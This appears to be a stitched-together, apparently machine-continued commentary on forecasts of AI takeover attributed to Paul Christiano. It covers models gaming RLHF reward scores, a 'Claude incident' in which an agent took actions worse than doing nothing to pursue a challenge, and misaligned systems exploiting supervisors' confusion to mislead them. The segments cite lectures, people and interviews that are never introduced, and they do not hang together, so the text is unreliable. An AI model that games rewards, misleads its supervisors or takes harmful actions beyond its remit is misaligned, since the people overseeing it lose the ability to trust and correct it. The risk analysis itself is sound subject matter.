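Paul Christiano lectured in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and people could not stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field connects the warning to training with RLHF, which rewards a model for high scores rather than teaching it to help people. Models are learning to game the scoring.

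The claim that training rewards scores rather than helpfulness does not require reversal. It would also be true of a noisy reward model that made AI systems steadily more helpful.

A takeover, by contrast, would be far worse than never having trained the system, so forecasting one requires a reversal that takes the true value below that baseline. Independent error in a fixed pool of candidates cannot produce such a reversal. The Claude incident offers some evidence that it can happen, because the agent took actions much worse than doing nothing in pursuit of its challenge. To show that training for high scores makes such behaviour more common, researchers would have to compare models at several stages of training and find that the behaviour increases with the scores.

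In the same lectures, Hinton compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult, which suggests another argument for the premise. If the supervisor's judgements merely become noisier as systems grow more capable, selecting on them helps less and less but needn't do harm. Selection does harm if systems with bad goals gain more from the supervisor's confusion than systems with good goals. This might happen because a system with good goals has less reason to mislead anyone.

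Much of Christiano's case has nothing to do with proxies. In the interview with Patel, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and a takeover risk in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He worries that other countries could steal the most powerful systems, making it hard for any company to slow down, and that companies' methods of assessing risk are too immature to detect trouble in time. His proposal that companies pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their research rests mainly on the danger of theft. It could be good advice even if harder optimisation always improved the models, so evidence that reward models have light-tailed errors would do little to weaken it.
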